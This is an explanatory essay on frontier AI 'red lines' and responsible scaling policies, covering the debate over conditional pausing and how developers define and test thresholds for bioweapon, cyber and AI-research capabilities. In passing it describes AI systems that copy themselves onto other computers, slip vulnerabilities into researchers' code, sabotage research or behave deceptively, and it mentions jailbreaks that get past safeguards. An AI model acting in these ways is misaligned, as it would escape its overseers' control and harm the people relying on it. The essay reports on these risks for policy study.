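# Red lines for frontier AI: promises not to deploy dangerous models, and why companies resisted them

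## What is a red line in frontier AI policy?

A red line in frontier AI policy is a limit, stated in advance by a developer, beyond which it will not deploy an AI model or will stop developing it. Red lines apply to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and cover severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other developers have published policies that contain such limits.

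A red line is a company's commitment, made in advance, to what it must do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. Without one, a company can test a model for a dangerous ability, find it, publish the result in full, and still have promised nothing about what it will do next. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) mentions both possibilities in passing when it says that test results feed into risk assessments, which "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, deployment and security. A red line requires an assessment that binds the decision, because one that only informs it leaves the company free to release the model anyway.

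### The four parts of a red line

A complete red line has a threshold, a test that shows whether a model has crossed it, a response that the developer must then make, and someone with the power to enforce that response. An invented policy shows what each part contributes. Suppose a company publishes the following:

> We will not release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon by more than ten percentage points. Before every release, an outside laboratory will have novices attempt harmless versions of the hardest steps, some with the model and some with only the internet. If the success rate is more than ten points higher with the model, neither customers nor our own staff will use it until it has safeguards that a team of hired attackers cannot get around. The regulator may inspect the results and forbid the release.

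Without the ten-point threshold, the laboratory would still run its trial, and might find that 30 per cent of novices succeed with the model and 15 per cent without it. But nobody would have decided beforehand whether that difference is too large, so the company would have to decide after the product is finished and a launch date is set.

If a red line sets a limit but has no test, no one learns whether a model has crossed it. The company can keep releasing models and truthfully report that it has no evidence of a crossing. A weak test is nearly as harmful, because a model may fail a task that it could do with better prompting or tools.

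If the document doesn't commit the company to withholding the model, the company can publish the fifteen-point gap and release the model the next day without breaking its commitments. Outsiders can easily miss this omission because the rest of the document may be long and technical, and may describe the danger frankly.

Without a regulator, the company has still made a promise, and breaking it would do some harm to its reputation and perhaps lead some staff to leave. But the company judges its own result, and it can rewrite the policy in the week that the result comes in.

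METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal that shaped many of these policies, lists five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Protections and response both concern what the developer must do, so the five reduce easily to four. For accountability, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was following its policy, criticise the policy, and see that the company did not change it in a rush. This is weaker than enforcement because it gives no one the power to stop a release.

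Most company policies fall short of the four-part standard, usually on enforcement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that developers had published by December 2025, before Anthropic changed its policy in 2026. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve had entries in the accountability category, but it covers intentions to set up oversight, inside or outside the company. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but it lets them define the thresholds.

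### Basic concepts

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition includes models that have not been proven dangerous, because many of the precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a new model can do. It leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, for which Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would be better. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

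A capability is something a model can do when a person makes a serious effort to get it done, which may be much more than it does in ordinary use. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished capability from propensity, a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully, and proposed separate tests for the two. Their nine dangerous capabilities include cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, and self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself to other computers and earns the money to keep running. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as its developer intended. They defined extreme harm as, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

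A capability threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability that triggers a set response. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever ability produces it. Nuclear safety has long used risk thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) cited the American requirement that a reactor design have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. In it, simeon_c, who works on AI standards, complained that the new company policies named worrying abilities without stating how much risk was acceptable. Setting a risk threshold for AI is difficult in practice because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model, so a figure for the model would be much less certain. To simeon_c, that uncertainty was itself a failure of risk management and did not excuse a looser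 standard.

A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be fit for release if the developer adds safeguards. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask, restrict who gets access, and protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. The risk that remains is called residual risk. Under the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024, residual risk has to stay below the threshold. Whether a company broke its promise by releasing a model that crossed a capability threshold therefore depends on how good the safeguards were and who judged them.

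Safeguards can fail. Users find ways of prompting, called jailbreaks, that get a model to break its rules, and anyone who obtains the weights can undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests.

Deployment means making a model available for use, either externally to customers or the public, or internally to the developer's own staff and systems. Shevlane and colleagues thought that even internal use could call for testing beforehand, notably where a model writes code for AI researchers and might be able to insert subtle vulnerabilities. In METR's firmer example, a developer that could not stop users inside or outside the company from getting help with biological weapons would have to refrain from deploying the model at all, "including internally". A promise that covers only public release lets a company use the same model in its own research indefinitely. Some red lines also cover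 development, because a thief can steal a model that nobody is using.

### Limits on capability and limits on use

Outside the companies, people often use "red line" to mean a ban on certain uses of AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, covers both unacceptable uses, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, and unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. A ban on surveillance binds the people who operate or use a system, and a model capable of it may stay on the market. If a behaviour is banned, the developer is bound instead and must, for example, build the system so that it refuses help with a biological weapon however cleverly the user asks.

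A capability limit comes earlier than either. It concerns what the model could do if the refusals failed, and it can apply before any user has made a request. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why rules about use might not be enough for frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread quickly once they exist. A ban on use also relies largely on detecting and punishing violations, which is too late if the violation is the release of a pathogen.

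Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, so a rule about the model's behaviour has little effect. If a capability is too dangerous to offer without safeguards, the developer would have to keep the weights private.

A capability limit is blunt because the knowledge that would help a weapon-maker overlaps with the knowledge that helps medical research. METR acknowledged this overlap, and would have let a developer keep deploying a model with such knowledge if the developer could prevent both misuse and theft. In practice, then, a capability limit usually allows release only once the safeguards are ready.

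### Where the idea came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., May 2023) had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research organisations. The paper recommended that developers delay or pause a training run if test results were worrying enough, and it listed a recommendation against deployment among the possible outcomes of a risk assessment. It also advised developers to avoid guaranteeing customers or investors that a particular model would ship on a particular date. The paper set no fixed line. It asked developers to write internal policies for responding "appropriately" to results, and left the content of those policies open.

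Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues proposed standard protocols under which a model's assessed risk would determine whether and how a company deployed it, from unrestricted release to no release. They did not expect self-regulation to be enough. Their options included a public authority that could identify and punish non-compliance, and a licence for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them.

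ARC Evals introduced the required response in September 2023, when it proposed that each developer adopt a responsible scaling policy. ARC Evals was then the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, and it became the independent organisation METR that December. It used "scaling" to mean pushing AI capabilities beyond what anyone has seen before. In the policy, the developer states the level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those protections improve. ARC Evals wanted to know whether the developer was prepared to pause under those conditions.

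Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, put it in a more general form in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to set them up. In his main example, the trigger was a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer could deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and could store it only if terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

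People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could sign the same commitment, which was part of its appeal. Those who expected dangerous models soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who thought the danger remote would expect to pay for little more than some tests. According to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others also recommended in *Science* that such commitments take effect when developers find "red-line capabilities" in a model.

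Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wrote that the framework would need the backing of regulation and probably international coordination.

### The 2023 dispute over conditional pausing

In the autumn of 2023, the proposal divided people who were equally worried about advanced AI. Some wanted an immediate halt, while a responsible scaling policy offered a conditional one. They disagreed about whether such a policy made a real pause more likely or replaced it.

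Paul Christiano, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the thinking behind the policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that a very good policy, implemented well, might cut the risk tenfold, and that even a preliminary one made a pause more likely by specifying when one would be required. He thought a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but would have serious downsides and be politically hard to get. He was less sure about the effects of pausing large training runs in the West alone, which might push development to places with laxer rules and allow rapid catch-up later.

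Karnofsky's position was close to this. If everyone had shared his estimate of the danger, he would have favoured a global pause backed by regulation. Since they did not, he promoted scaling policies, because he thought many more people could agree to pause under stated conditions than to pause immediately. He feared that a badly designed partial pause might end in a burst of faster progress.

Connor Leahy and Gabe, a co-author who gave only a first name, campaigned for a halt and thought this sort of pragmatism did real harm. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed work towards human-level AI should stop, but in public argued far more loudly for scaling policies than for a halt. As a result, they argued, politicians and investors heard that there was an acceptable way to continue, and the demand for a moratorium came to look extreme. They accused the policies' supporters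 of helping to "safety-wash scaling" and called their reticence about their private views lying.

That last charge was the weakest part of the case. One reader replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without being dishonest. Another asked whether most of the people accused held the belief at all, and the evidence that they did came from private conversations that outsiders could not check. The complaint about framing is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A developer can cite its conditional promise as proof that an unconditional pause is unnecessary, whatever the promise's designers intended.

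ARC Evals edited its proposal because, as METR explained in a footnote, readers had feared it would seem to prefer conditional pauses even to an immediate pause that the world could achieve reliably. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* preserves what appears to be the original opening, which describes the policies as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. The version of 26 October 2023 still makes a strong case for them, but it adds that voluntary commitments will be insufficient and that the policies are no substitute for regulation. simeon_c also wanted to change the name from "responsible scaling policies" to "voluntary safety commitments", and Christiano granted that people could reasonably object to calling a company responsible if it caused a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

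Both camps ultimately wanted binding rules, and much of their disagreement was about whether voluntary policies would help or hinder them politically. Christiano expected voluntary policies to give lawmakers working practices to build on, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made regulation harder. Leahy and Gabe expected the policies to reduce the pressure for anything stronger. Neither side had much evidence in 2023. Christiano cited his impression of what people with more policy experience believed, and his opponents cited what they kept hearing in meetings.

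*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, raised a different problem, that the conditions can loosen as models improve. It argued that an if-then commitment written in 2020 might well have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Because models have since done such things, or come close, it argued that companies should now behave as though they had made the commitment then. No company had made that promise in 2020, so none had broken it, and the argument relies on a guess about what people would have written.

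## How are dangerous-capability thresholds defined?

A developer that sets a red line has to decide what to measure. It can limit the computing power used to train a model, the tasks the model can do, what a malicious person could achieve with its help, or the harm it is likely to cause. Computing power is the easiest to measure and likely harm is the hardest, although preventing harm is the purpose of a red line. Most developers have chosen to limit capabilities, with wording that leaves much to their own judgement.

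### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and more training compute has generally produced more capable models. But the number does not show whether a model can provide information about pathogens. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) called compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommended using it only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer attention.

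A capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through producing a known pathogen, tracks danger more directly than compute does, and developers can test for it, though not easily. It is still a proxy, because the harm also depends on how many people want to make a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues had the impression that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold stricter than necessary. A company may also tolerate far more risk from cyber attacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because the two thresholds have no common unit.

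The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) adds outcome-based thresholds. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. An outcome-based threshold is defined by how much a model would help someone cause a particular disaster, such as a non-expert building a biological weapon. This keeps the test close to real harm, but the developer has to think of the right scenarios and make them realistic. In practice, outcome-based thresholds often differ only slightly from capability thresholds. For example, the Forum lists a Meta threshold that is met when small groups with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols, and a capability threshold might use almost the same words.

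In other industries, risk thresholds are usually numerical. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

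In principle, Koessler and colleagues preferred risk thresholds. A regulator could apply the same limit, in deaths or dollars, to cyber attacks and biological weapons, and let companies find the cheapest way of meeting it. Fixing the limit in advance also makes a high estimate harder to excuse, but it may tempt the company to produce a lower one. Because there are few past incidents, estimates depend on modelling and expert opinion, and a company that wants a low estimate can probably get one. Koessler and colleagues suggested having different assessors estimate each step of an attack, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, so that none of them would produce the final estimate.

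Someone also has to choose the limit, and even long-established industries disagree about it. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the maximum yearly likelihood is one in a million under a British threshold for transporting dangerous substances and one in 100 billion under a Swiss threshold for fixed installations and tunnels.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to decide a release on their own.

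### From capability to risk: an invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose five groups a year attempt a biological attack, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success using existing tools. Without safeguards, a new model would raise each group's chance to 1 per cent. The developer has promised to keep the chance of a successful attack in any year below 1 per cent.

If each of the five attempts has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all five fail is (1 − *p*)⁵, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Without the model, this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. With the model, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent, which is well over the limit.

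The developer then adds safeguards. The model had added 0.9 percentage points to the chance of each attempt. Safeguards that remove 90 per cent of this uplift leave 0.09 points, so each attempt now has a 0.19 per cent chance of success and the yearly figure falls to about 0.95 per cent. Slightly weaker safeguards would not be enough:

| Situation | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success a year | Below 1%? |
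|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10% | 0.50% | Yes |
| Model without safeguards | 1.00% | 4.90% | No |
| Safeguards remove 80% of the uplift | 0.28% | 1.39% | No |
| Safeguards remove 90% of the uplift | 0.19% | 0.95% | Yes |

The underlying capability is the same in the last three rows, so testing the model with its safeguards switched off would give the same result each time, but only one of the three versions meets the risk limit. The break-even point is about 89 per cent, so the developer would need to know whether its safeguards stop 88 or 90 per cent of the help, and it is hard to imagine a test that precise.

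The same calculation can be worked backwards to turn the risk limit into a capability threshold. With five attempts a year, a 1 per cent limit allows each attempt about a 0.2 per cent chance of success. The developer should therefore require safeguards once a model without them would raise an attacker's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. This is a small version of the method that Koessler and colleagues recommended. It is difficult to apply in practice because no trial with a few hundred volunteers could detect such a change.

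The answer also depends on facts unrelated to the model, such as the number of attempts each year. With ten attempts a year, the version with better safeguards would give a yearly chance of about 1.9 per cent and exceed the limit. A company would struggle to estimate the number of attempts because governments hold most of the intelligence about potential attackers.

Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk rather than the total risk considered so far. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart-attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark-attack deaths. In the example, the better-protected model nearly doubles the yearly risk but adds less than half a percentage point to it.

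A limit on the increase in risk needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. If a rival's model already gives attackers a 1 per cent chance of success, the new model may add almost nothing even without safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warned against including rivals' unreleased models in the baseline, since each company might then act recklessly because it expected the others to.

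### How much harm, and which dangers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusual in putting figures on the harm it aims to prevent. It defines severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, or "the death or grave injury of thousands of people". The economic figure matches Shevlane and colleagues' figure for extreme harm, but OpenAI's human toll is lower. OpenAI's definition sets a level of severity but no limit on how likely such an event may be, so it is not a risk threshold.

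Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July, defines catastrophic risk as threats such as human extinction or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but does not quantify it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, distinguishes "severe" from merely "significant" harm but quantifies neither.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level opens a new route with "no ready precedent". OpenAI tracks a danger this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability is a problem because a danger may be severe long before anyone knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts such dangers in a separate group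 for research. That group includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which Google covers with the same threshold as biological and chemical weapons.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Developers agree more closely about biological weapons than about anything else. By May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had found that the policies of six member companies used slight variations on the same threshold. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

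A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for "non-novel" weapons if it can significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches Google's critical capability level, the company's term for its main kind of threshold, if its help to actors with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

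These definitions rely heavily on words such as "significant" and "meaningful". The Forum acknowledged that such words leave developers to decide how much uplift is acceptable, and that this makes it hard to compare one company's judgement with another's. In the invented example, an attacker's chance of success rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. One assessor could reasonably call that increase insignificant because 99 attempts in 100 still fail, while another could call it significant because the attacker is ten times as likely to succeed.

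The names of the levels can also be misleading. In the policies the Forum compared, Microsoft's Critical level included a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would call roughly the same ability High.

The baseline matters here for the same reason as in the calculation. If developers compare each new model with whatever is freely available at the time, including other AI models, each release may seem to add little while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Comparing with the resources of a fixed year prevents this, though the Forum thought this might become too inflexible as the world changes. Anthropic's earlier threshold compared full access to a model with the online resources of 2023, for an attacker with funding and up to a year. The non-novel threshold in version 3.4 has no baseline year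 or time limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have a higher threshold, for weapons that do not yet exist. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the pathogens in the most serious class used by the CDC, the American public health agency. A model also reaches this level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer or synthesize a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

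Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold in May 2026. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the current version, a model crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whose absence is now the main obstacle. In Anthropic's scenario, the model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts. The harm need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

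Anthropic said the change would better track the threat it was concerned about. The change lowered the amount of harm required but seems to have raised the level of ability required. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work without replacing a specialist the team lacks could have crossed the February threshold but probably would not cross the current one.

Google has added a "tracked capability level" below its critical levels, which covers help with attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that staff have some warning if a model might cross a critical level before the next full assessment.

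### Cyber attack

OpenAI defines dangerous cyber capability mainly by what the model can do. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real attacks.

A model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed) "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI repeated this definition in August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, when it announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached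 this level.

Testers can observe these feats, but they still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. The definition of Critical also does not obviously cover a model that could do enormous damage to poorly defended systems, such as those in hospitals with outdated software.

Google defines its cyber threshold by the harm a model could cause. A model crosses it if it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm combines likelihood with severity, so this resembles a risk threshold without a number. The threshold would cover the hospitals, but an outsider cannot tell from it what a model would have to do to cross it. Google's threshold for biological and chemical weapons has the same weakness.

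Anthropic has no cyber threshold in version 3.4 of its RSP. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, noted that Anthropic listed cyber operations there only as a subject that would "require significant investigation". Anthropic says the policy is just one part of its approach to safety, and a separate usage policy covers other risks. Still, a model's cyber capabilities could meet OpenAI's definition of Critical without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's RSP.

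### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research is dangerous mainly because it might bring other dangers sooner. If such models speed up the development of their successors, a company could cross its thresholds for weapons and cyber attack before its safeguards are ready. All three companies have a threshold for AI research capability, and they all define it by the pace of progress as well as by what a model can do.

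A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, or if it produces an improvement as large as the step between two of OpenAI's 2024 models, o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator, since much of the acceleration would already have happened by the time anyone could confirm it.

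Google sets separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI development. A model reaches the acceleration level if developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

Anthropic has changed its definition several times. Its original policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research and relied on one for autonomous replication, which concerns whether a model can copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not justify stronger safeguards. It kept replication as a point at which to carry out further tests, and added a threshold for AI research:

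| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions |
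| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same replacement test, or progress at double both that expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant AI contributions |

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, which let a developer get more from the same computing power. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained in a footnote what doubling the rate would mean, and version 3.4 keeps the explanation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because growth compounds, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

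Anthropic added that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, and by its own figures AI could greatly speed up a company's research without reaching the threshold. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year instead of threefold. With computing power still tripling, the effective scale-up would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate. To reach the 81-fold threshold while computing power still tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 27-fold in the year, three times its usual pace.

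The February 2026 version compared progress with a fixed period of history, but a company might beat that record by hiring more people or buying more chips. In April Anthropic tried to isolate the contribution of AI by comparing progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, and estimating it becomes harder as the company's researchers come to use AI for nearly everything. Anthropic made the causal part of the test fairly easy to meet, requiring only that it be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

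The July revision dealt with a case in which these forces cancel out. Suppose good ideas became harder to find, which would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it again, so the observed pace stayed the same. The company would meet the doubling condition under the April wording, because it would be moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but not under the July wording, because it would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up their own development more and more. It argued that a steady overall pace would suggest the trend will continue rather than accelerate. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

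Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the only concern is runaway acceleration. But a company that relies on AI for half of its progress is also exposed to sabotage by those systems, whether or not that progress is speeding up. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that companies rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects later. That threshold depends partly on how a company uses its models, so one company could meet it while another with identical models does not.

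The replacement test avoids having to estimate progress without AI, but a company whose models did nearly all of its research would not meet it if a few scientists remained indispensable. Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. In 2025 it had such a threshold, for the automation of entry-level research, but left it out of the February 2026 rewrite.

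## How does a company decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

No company can test directly whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because someone would have to make one. Testers use harmless substitutes, and senior staff judge what the results imply about the real danger. The large developers follow broadly similar steps, and each step leaves the company some discretion.

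### From threat model to sign-off

A company starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to such harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, as METR noted in its comparison of company policies.

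Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, the research group SecureBio and elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these consultations highlighted that AI would help mostly with long processes, over repeated conversations. A model's ability to state the formula of a nerve agent is therefore very weak evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests match the danger.

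The company then builds proxy tests, which are safe to run but require some of the same knowledge or skill as the dangerous task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists seven biological evaluations for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code. They range from multiple-choice questions to sessions in which specialists worked with the model for several hours. Because OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, it concentrates on biology and uses the results to classify chemical capability as well.

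A proxy test can mislead if the model has already seen the answers or can look them up, which testers call contamination. ChatGPT agent could search online, so a high score might show only that it was good at searching. Contamination matters less for a threshold based on uplift than for one based on reasoning ability, because a malicious user can use a correct answer wherever it came from.

Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They may use a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains not to refuse dangerous requests, and give it tools and several attempts. For hacking challenges, OpenAI measures how often a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. The 72 per cent figure better represents an attacker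 who can keep trying.

OpenAI described its test results as a lower bound on what the model could do, because better prompting or further training might reveal more. Technical problems can also lower a score. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches and calculations. On the affected questions, it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared covered trying to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

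A score means little without a human baseline. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent and earlier models with people on three written tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Human baseline | Models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All higher, including the much older GPT-4o |
| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | All lower than both |
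| Tacit knowledge, the kind gained by working in the field | 63% (80th-percentile PhD expert), 80% (expert consensus) | All higher than the first, none higher than the second |

A company could use this table to argue either that its model outperforms most experts or that it does worse than an ordinary expert. Neither comparison shows whether a novice could act on the model's answers in a laboratory, which is what OpenAI's High threshold concerns.

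Someone has to weigh the test results together. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks when assessing their models, but most companies did not. Outsiders can check a fixed score more easily than an overall judgment, but the score is useful only if the test measures the dangerous capability well.

The last step is sign-off. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on a model Anthropic released in February 2026, describes the company's process. One team evaluates the model's capabilities, a second team criticises the findings, and the case goes to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then "decides whatever he wants", in thezvi's flippant phrase. The internal reviewers can advise him but not overrule him.

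### Showing a capability and failing to rule it out

A company can rule out a capability by finding a necessary step that the model cannot do. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus, even after testers have tried hard to elicit the answers, it is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the whole process. Showing that a model has the capability is much harder, because passing a test on one step does not show that the model could help with the rest.

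By 2025 the leading models could pass many of the easier tests that companies had previously used to rule out the danger. But companies still had no proof that a novice could use the models' answers to make a weapon. They had to decide what to do with a model that they could not show to be either safe or dangerous.

Anthropic's policy, as *Activating ASL3 protections* explains, required the company to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one. Anyone who wanted to release a model with weaker protection therefore had to show that it was far enough below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking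 biological weapons.

The argument for adding safeguards when a company "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold is that missing a danger is worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. Safeguards on a harmless model add computing costs and sometimes block a legitimate biologist, but people may die if a dangerous model lacks them. Proof also takes time to obtain, and Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold.

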